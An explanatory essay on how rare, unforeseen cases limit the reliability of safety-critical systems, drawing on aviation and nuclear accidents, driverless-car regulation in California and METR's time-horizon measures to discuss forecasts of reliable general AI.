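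Less than five months later, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were flying the plane, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Their control inputs destabilised the plane and it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

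A pilot can usually recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The startled co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 never grasped that the plane was stalling, and all 228 people aboard died, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

The crew of flight 447 had a procedure for losing the airspeed readings, but it didn't help because they never connected it with what they were seeing. The French investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012) lists this as one step in the accident. The crew of flight 1549, by contrast, knew at once that both engines had failed, but their checklist didn't suit the situation.

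### Procedures that don't require a diagnosis

Nuclear engineers had faced the same problem 30 years earlier. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that equipment failures started the accident at the Pennsylvania plant on 28 March 1979, and that human errors made it much worse. A relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A misleading instrument reading led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

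Emergency procedures at the time mostly covered specific accidents, such as a broken pipe. Operators first had to identify the accident, then follow the instructions for it. If they misidentified it, or if several things failed together, the instructions could make matters worse. Writing a procedure for every combination of failures isn't feasible.

Symptom-based procedures start from the state of the plant instead. Operators check a short list of safety functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether there is enough water over the core, whether heat is leaving the reactor, and whether the containment building is sealed. If a reading is outside its limits, they take steps to restore that function, whatever the cause. The list stays the same length no matter how many failures could cause the readings. At Three Mile Island, a procedure of this kind might have directed the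 operators to restore cooling even while they misunderstood the leak.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made new emergency procedures part of its action plan, as Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981) explain in *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC later sent plant owners detailed requirements for upgrading their procedures.

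Operators still had a use for diagnosis, however, and the new guidelines from Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, covered both particular events and general safety functions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes operators checking that the automatic safety systems have worked, following a fixed series of questions to choose a procedure, and then bringing the plant to a safe state that can last until experts step in. A correct diagnosis can help operators respond faster and more specifically, while maintaining the general safety functions protects the plant if the diagnosis is wrong.

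Doctors work in a similar way when a patient collapses. They stabilize breathing and blood pressure before they know the cause, which gives them time to make the diagnosis they still need. In an Addison's crisis, for example, fluids can support blood pressure for a while, but the patient also needs the missing hormone.

It's hard to say how much safer the new procedures made nuclear plants, because serious accidents are so rare and so much else changed at the same time. Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported substantial changes across its own work and the industry's. The procedures also depend on instruments that show the state of the plant correctly.

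### Drills that pilots can't predict

Pilots could also learn to recognise emergencies better. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator to see whether ordinary drills teach this. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

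In one study, all 18 pilots responded correctly when emergencies came as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers changed the circumstances, according to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The summary doesn't give the number of errors, so the size of the drop is unclear. Geven attributes the difficulty to predictable drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its many possible forms.

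*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) tested whether unpredictable, varied practice better prepares pilots for surprises. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them. One group knew what would fail and repeated the same version several times. The other knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed the failures and varied their timing and the wind.

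All the pilots then faced two surprises. In one, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to their practice. In the other, an engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each fault separately, but had to work out how to land with both.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and rudder: landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
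| Engine and rudder: landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Engine and rudder: lost control | 0 | 4 |
| Airspeed: average time to identify the fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in successful landings is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The airspeed fault was the one most like what began the Air France accident, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. Varied practice therefore helped pilots combine what they had practised, but there is no clear sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

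The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify faults during training, so an instructor who judged the two programmes by drill performance might have chosen the wrong one. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts until an emergency years later. The researchers also made the drills more varied and less predictable at the same time, so they can't say which change mattered more.

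A study of surgical training offers some support for varied practice. Vamadevan, Konge and Bjerrum (2024), in *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, randomly assigned 36 people to either varied or self-directed practice of keyhole surgery on a simulator. The varied-practice group did better. However, the study didn't compare varied practice with repetitive drills, and it tested skill with instruments, not the ability to recognise a crisis.

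After the Air France accident, the BEA called for training to help crews recognise and cope with unusual events, as Werfelman (2012) reported in *Expect the Unexpected*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (2018) drafted a model circular that includes flying by hand without reliable airspeed in pilots' regular training. This prepares pilots for one known problem, but the next accident may involve a fault that their training doesn't cover.

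### Startle, lost practice and rare targets

Better drills can't remove every human weakness, including startle, the body's sudden stress response to a threat. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios alone in a simulator while listening to numbers and clicking once for odd and twice for even.

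Each extra point on a five-point scale of startle slowed the pilots' answers by about 0.05 seconds. Surprise had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for startle. An engine failure slowed answers by about 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off and reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points. In this experiment, controlling the damaged plane took much more of the pilots' attention than being startled did, which helps explain why a second pilot is so useful. Startle may do more harm in a real emergency, because these pilots knew they were safe.

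Skills also fade without use, and automation can give people less chance to use them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave people with the tasks they can't automate, which are often the hardest (Bainbridge, quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018).

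Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a year, of which ten are hard. If a machine takes over the 990 easy ones, the operator still has to handle the ten hard ones, but no longer gets practice from the rest. The operator may also have to take over suddenly, without having followed what led up to the problem. A later review, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, found that these problems remained.

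*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control a plane fairly well. How well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flight seemed to depend on how actively they had been supervising the automation. Flight 447's crew also had trouble with this kind of thinking, since they didn't work out what the plane was doing.

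People also tend to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in overlapping, see-through photographs. The volunteers missed far more tools when tools seldom appeared. This low-prevalence effect matters for mammograms, where about 0.5% of scans show cancer, and one sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found that people were especially likely to miss extremely rare items.

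*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) disputed part of the explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people get used to answering quickly, and many of the misses are hasty responses that they can correct if given the chance. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but a pilot or driver may not have time to correct a mistake.

### Which methods carry over to AI?

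Symptom-based procedures seem to carry over best to AI, because they don't require examples of every danger. In a traffic break, a self-driving car could follow a simple rule of staying back if a patrol car has its lights on and all the traffic behind it has slowed without passing. The rule works whether the officers are dealing with debris, an accident or something nobody has thought of. Similarly, a car that detects water of unknown depth doesn't need to know whether it came from a river or a burst pipe.

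The method requires detecting the symptom and having a response that is safe whatever the cause. Both are harder for a car on the road than for a nuclear plant, which has a small set of safety functions that engineers understand well. A car that stops may avoid a flood but block an ambulance, so stopping whenever the software is unsure is not always a safe fallback.

Varied drills also seem to carry over to AI models, with the same limit as for pilots. The pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment could handle a combination of failures they had practised, but showed no clear gain on an unrelated one. FourCastNet's forecasts of severe cyclones had a similar limit. Developers should therefore vary the setting, timing and combination of known dangers, but not expect this to prepare a model for every unknown one. They will also need far more practice runs than the pilots did, because the pilots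 already averaged more than 8,000 flight hours.

Checklists help people remember steps under stress. Software can store those steps without forgetting them, but a language model can still overlook evidence in its input. A forced check may therefore help the model too, as it seemed to for ECR-Agent on the MedEinst test.

The licence test may be the human practice that carries over least well to AI. An examiner watches a learner driver for less than an hour and assumes that someone who stops for one school bus understands why and will stop for the next one on a different street. The learner's years of experience as a pedestrian and passenger support that assumption. Software may have learned something much narrower. Waymo's cars, for example, could stop for a school bus and still drive on too early.

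Passing a small test is also weak statistical evidence. By the rule of three, if a system passes all 30 scenarios in a test, examiners can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 10% in situations like those. The result is even weaker evidence if developers know the scenarios in advance, because they can train the system for them. Casner, Geven and Williams found a similar weakness in pilots, who did well in familiar emergencies but struggled with new versions. Examiners could keep the scenarios secret and vary them widely, but they would have to test again after each major software update.

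Companies often rely on people to catch what the software misses. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. Her argument also applies to remote assistants for driverless cars, though the NTSB did not explain in its preliminary findings why the assistant in Austin misjudged the school bus.

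Checking software's decisions gets harder as the software improves. Someone who checks 500 decisions a day will see an error about every two days if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, but only once in 20 days if the rate is one in 10,000. Companies could add staged errors to the queue and tell checkers immediately whether they caught them. In laboratory searches, this has reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target the researchers had staged.

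## How can a system be deployed before it can handle every rare case?

Developers can keep a system out of conditions it handles badly, and make it stop or ask for help when something unfamiliar comes up anyway. But a detector that catches most rare cases may raise a hundred false alarms for each real one, and stopping on a freeway is dangerous. Regulators can let a fleet grow in stages and withdraw permission for whatever it does badly. People still disagree about whether a regulator should accept a known danger in a system that saves lives overall.

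### Limiting where the system works

In 2018, Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing, which covered a few towns around Palo Alto, speeds up to 65 miles per hour, and weather no worse than fog and light rain (Stumpf, 2018, *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*). A narrow operational design domain like this protects against dangers that nobody has listed. For example, a car that never drives in snow avoids every failure that snow might cause.

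A pilot decides whether the weather is too bad to fly, but a driverless car has nobody aboard to make that decision. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car must therefore enforce its own operating limits and respond safely if a sudden change puts it outside them.

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that require much the same. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the declared domain. They must also list conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably, which may include snow, fog or construction zones, and describe what a vehicle does when it encounters one.

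A car can easily check its speed and location against such limits. A limit on construction zones is harder to apply, because the car has to recognise the zone first. Waymo's cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closure signs, so a rule against entering closed lanes would not have kept them out.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Suppose a fleet makes a million trips, 100 of which involve a rare danger. A detector catches 90% of the dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips. That means 90 real alarms, 10 missed dangers and about 10,000 needless stops, so only about one alarm in 110 is real. Screening a million people for an equally rare disease with an equally accurate test would miss 10 patients and send about 10,000 healthy people for further tests.

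The detector is still worth using if catching a rare case prevents more than about 111 times the harm of a needless stop. That is likely if the danger could kill someone and the stop delays the car by a minute on a quiet street. It is less clear on a freeway, where a needless stop could cause a crash.

Asking for help can be less disruptive than stopping. If 1% of Waymo's half a million weekly trips raised a false alarm, the cars would send about 5,000 needless questions a week, or 30 an hour. A small team of remote assistants could probably answer them, but the team would have to stay alert even though nearly every alarm was false.

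A detector can look for cases unlike the training data, for disagreement between several predictions, or for low confidence. Results from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt the last two. Sun and colleagues' model, trained without severe storms, produced forecasts of Hurricane Lee that agreed with one another but were all wrong. Singh's medical search assigned almost as much confidence to its wrong suggestions as to its right ones. Several of Braitsch and colleagues' language models gave a diagnosis after asking for very little information.

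Waymo's software did better in two of its best-known failures. It flagged the water in San Antonio as possibly too deep, and it asked a remote assistant about the school bus in Austin. But these are single incidents, and none of this evidence includes both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of a detector in everyday use.

Developers also can't measure how often a detector catches dangers they don't know about. They could estimate it by deleting a known danger from the training data, as in the weather forecasting test, and checking whether the detector flags that danger as unfamiliar. The estimate would be too high if the unknown dangers looked more like ordinary driving than the deleted one did.

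### Handing over or stopping

Some automated cars need a person in the driver's seat who can take over when the software alerts them. That person may be out of practice and have only seconds to understand the problem. A car without a driver has to signal for remote help or reach what California's rules call a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop in a safe place.

Other drivers can usually see a car stopped on a quiet street and go around it, but on a freeway they approach much faster and may have no free lane to move into. The California DMV therefore requires manufacturers to explain how a failing car will move a safe distance from the traffic lanes, where practicable.

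A surgical robot that stops while cutting near an artery could leave the patient bleeding. Depending on the stage of the operation, the safest response might be to hold still, withdraw the instrument or let a surgeon finish. A diagnostic model has an easier fallback, because it can give no answer and refer the patient to a doctor, which may delay treatment but doesn't leave an operation unfinished.

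Even on a city street, the usual safe response can be wrong. Koopman and Widen describe an accident in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but hit the person. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Pulling over is often sensible after a crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

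A stopped car can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, although nobody definitively showed that any had harmed a person. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such an order may not help if a car has stopped because its software can't work out where to go.

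### When every copy fails at once

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given day. On average, one car gets stuck per day. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. But if the only cause is a citywide blackout that strands the whole fleet about once every 1,000 days, the average is still one car per day, but all 1,000 cars block the streets at once.

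Koopman and Widen cite an incident in which a nearby concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis. California now requires companies to use a backup communications network and describe what their cars can do if the link fails.

Shared errors also make a second check less useful. The table shows the earlier example with a second detector, where the car stops if either detector raises an alarm.

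| Detectors | Rare cases missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Two identical copies | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Two with unrelated errors | 1 | about 20,000 |

Adding an identical copy of the first detector doesn't help if it receives the same data. Adding a detector whose errors are unrelated to the first's catches nine more rare cases but also causes 10,000 more needless stops. Real detectors would probably fall between these two extremes, because different models often learn from similar data and make errors on the same cases.

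### Expanding in stages

Starting with a small fleet limits the damage from a fault that every vehicle shares. In California, companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment. For ordinary cars, each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*.

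These distances are far too short to reveal rare dangers. By the rule of three, driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence only that the injury crash rate was below about one per 33,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is about one injury crash per 149,000 miles.

A company must also test for another 25,000 miles before adding a new type of road or a new area, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A software update that changes none of the items on the state's list doesn't require a new application. But an update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Companies can reduce this risk by installing each update on a few cars first.

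A larger fleet can have more crashes in total even as each car gets safer. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, while accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles.

### Monitoring and withdrawing permission

California requires driverless car companies to file crash reports and quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and immobilised vehicles. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices can record dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, but only if an officer sees them.

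When a problem appears, the state can restrict the fleet's size, operating area, road types, weather conditions or hours, or require a test driver in each car. It can impose these measures immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did with November's freeway ban.

The state must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem, but the rules don't specify how much evidence that takes. By the rule of three, a car would have to handle about 300 varied road closures without a mistake to show that it fails at fewer than 1% of them. CBS News reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence safely. The evidence should cover many kinds of closure and span several months, since the November incidents happened more than four months after Waymo returned to freeways in June.

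### Does a better average justify a known danger?

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, and driverless cars would kill 900. If regulators wait five years for better cars, 500 more people will die. According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the idea of deploying cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers was popularised by Kalra and Groves in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. A more extreme version would accept extra deaths at first if that made the cars safer sooner. A German government ethics commission rejected this in 2017, saying that regulators should license such cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers.

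Koopman and Widen want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers on average, but they don't think that is enough, partly because the average can hide a dangerous component. If a new car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the braking could make the new car safer overall even if its self-driving software made it more dangerous. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, though they still did much better than the average US vehicle. Human drivers supervised that feature, so the figure doesn't apply directly to driverless cars.

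Their second reason concerns who gets hurt. They imagine cars that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Many people would find this unacceptable because it puts new risks on one group to protect others. Road workers are in a similar position when a driverless car enters their closed lane, since they face a new danger and may never ride in such a car.

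Banning the imaginary cars would double the number of deaths, and those extra victims matter just as much. But regulators seldom have to choose between accepting a danger and banning a whole fleet. They can require a fix, or keep the cars away from school buses until the fix is ready, and preserve most of the benefit.

The dispute therefore depends largely on the downsides of controlling each danger. If a restriction sends passengers back to more dangerous human drivers, more people could die. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether California's ban has this effect. Koopman welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier action. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said the data still show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but that the cars often can't understand context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi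 rides on US freeways* (2026).

### Where the rules draw the line

Carmakers using ISO 26262, an older safety standard, usually assess one hazard at a time and treat a vehicle as safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks, so they could treat a vehicle as safe even if its many small risks are unacceptable when combined.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, focuses on overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks. Developers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the safety case includes evidence about fallback performance. The standard lists many unusual conditions to consider, but it lets developers define "safe."

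California requires a safety case too, but its own officials judge whether the risk is acceptable. Before approving deployment, they must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this term. After deployment, officials can impose a restriction because of one recurring danger, and the listed grounds for doing so don't require them to compare the fleet's overall record with that of human drivers.

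In medicine, the international standard ISO 14971 sets an order for controlling risks. According to UL, the organisation behind UL 4600, manufacturers must first try to make the design safe. If that isn't practicable, they can add protective measures such as alarms, and written warnings come last. For example, if a diagnostic model does badly on children, its developers should first try to improve it or prevent it from running on children's records. The next option would be an alert to the doctor, and the last would be a warning in the manual. The standard also counts mental distress from a false positive diagnosis as harm, so manufacturers must consider the harm that false alarms can cause.

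## What do rare cases imply for forecasts of reliable general AI?

With operating limits and human helpers, companies can use AI before it is reliable everywhere. Forecasts of when AI will manage without those limits and helpers differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Rare cases have little effect on when AI can do most office tasks some of the time, but they matter far more for when people can leave it to work alone where a mistake is dangerous. The best models reportedly now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, but the usual measure requires only a 50% success rate. Simple extrapolations from a model released earlier in 2026 put the task length at 99.9% reliability between about 15 seconds and a minute and a half.

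### Different definitions of general AI

A programmer can make good use of a model that succeeds half the time by discarding its failures, but a car that handled half of its traffic breaks correctly would be dangerous. Whether "general AI" has to be as reliable as we would want the car to be depends on how the term is defined.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of general AI, which requires the AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of them will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, is 2047. Rare cases matter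 under this definition because it covers every such occupation. Air traffic control is mostly non-physical, for example, so an AI that handled normal traffic perfectly but failed in emergencies wouldn't qualify.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Judges can ask about only a limited number of strange situations, so passing wouldn't rule out rare failures.

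Other forecasts are about when AI will fully automate AI research. Researchers can repeat a failed experiment, so a system could reach this milestone and still be unfit to drive alone in a flood. People also distinguish between tasks and jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some AI researchers may imagine machines that are better than people at every task, while people keep a few jobs, such as priest.

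### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. A 16-hour horizon is the time a person would take, not how long the model works.

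*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Estimates below 16 hours were also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

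On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

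The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's researchers on several ways their original tasks differed from real work. A computer could score every task, no task involved other AI agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. Very few had serious consequences for a single mistake. The last difference matters most for emergencies, where one wrong action may be impossible to undo.

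### What a 16-hour horizon implies at 99.9%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one for any other success rate, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treats a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If every extra hour of human work adds the same chance of failure, success declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

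chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on a quarter of 32-hour tasks, and has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

At 80% reliability, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, so the horizon is 5.2 hours. It falls to 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%. Each further "nine" of reliability shortens it about tenfold.

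METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts. The comparison is rough because the 50% horizon of 16 hours was only a lower bound, and because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so an error in the curve affects both. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as four hours. Other models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

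We can see how much this matters by fitting METR's type of curve to the two Mythos Preview figures and extending it.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The two methods differ by a factor of five at 99.9%, and we can't determine from METR's data which is closer. The set has only 228 tasks, so even if a model passed every one, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about 1.3%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in a model's success rate could move its 99% horizon by many minutes.

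### Do models fail at random or on particular tasks?

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve drawn from many different tasks can't establish this.

Suppose a model never fails on half of all tasks, and on the rest its chance of success halves with each hour of task length. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and about 56% on three-hour tasks. A quarter of attempts fail in the first hour, but only a tenth of the remaining attempts fail in the third. The failure rate falls because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, not because any individual task gets safer with time.

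Running the same task several times provides better evidence. If a model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, its repeated runs will agree more often than if chance decided every attempt. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models in METR's first release suggest that the risk of failure rises during a task. But these estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the result for the later release changes with how METR obtained the human times.

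For rare cases, the unanimous runs matter more than the direction of the risk. A model with an 80% success rate may be failing on the same fifth of tasks each time. If developers can identify those tasks, they can assign them to people, and the model may be very reliable on the rest. If they can't, trying again won't help, and a user whose problem is one of those tasks will find the model useless however high its average success rate.

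### Real work is harder than the benchmark

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents complete real research work inside the companies. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In Ord's model, both increases imply that the agents' half-life doubled in about seven and a half months. That is fast, but half the rate of improvement on METR's benchmark.

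In the same figures, short tasks seem to fail more often than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, 46% success on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, three times as long as Naam's figure. Some failures probably have little to do with task length. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

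Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two top its index of AI capabilities.

### Could faster research solve the problem?

Those who expect rapid change think AI will soon speed up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who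 think that faster-growing spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz is also alarmed, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

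Some who expect automated research also expect it to find methods that learn from far fewer examples. This is possible in principle, since people learn to drive in far fewer miles than Waymo's cars have driven. Such a method would weaken the log-linear trend and help most with rare categories. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in data, algorithms or computing power over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. However, the index behind its estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so a faster rise in the index isn't evidence that models are learning rare cases from fewer examples.

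Automated researchers could work efficiently on the problem of rare cases, because they could run deletion tests like those on the FourCastNet weather model without waiting for an accident. It would be harder for them to prove that a car is safe, because faster research doesn't speed up the collection of road miles.

The forecasting panel seems too cautious about benchmarks. Its median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as it is for Mythos Preview, then GPT-6 Astra already succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about eight hours. Even if the panel was too cautious here, the same may not be true of its 2050 forecast, which is about AI outdoing professionals in every non-physical occupation.

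### How much does each further nine cost?

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software, said general AI was about a decade away. He described the work as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% success takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. At Waymo's half a million trips a week, 99.9% success would still mean 500 failed trips a week, and reducing that to one every two weeks would take three more nines.

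Ord's model gives a similar pattern over time. Each extra nine of reliability shortens the horizon tenfold, and a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that is about a year per nine for tasks of a given length. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. He and the optimists may therefore agree that each nine takes the same amount of time, but they disagree about how long that is and whether progress on software tasks helps predict it in other fields.

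If each extra nine of reliability took the same effort, that would be better than what collecting examples achieves. In the earlier power-law calculation, cutting the unseen share tenfold took 1,000 times as many cases. Developers can add nines at a constant pace only if their data, computing power or methods improve very quickly, or if models handle many unseen cases correctly. METR's trend comes from years in which spending on AI grew enormously, so it doesn't show that each nine takes the same effort.

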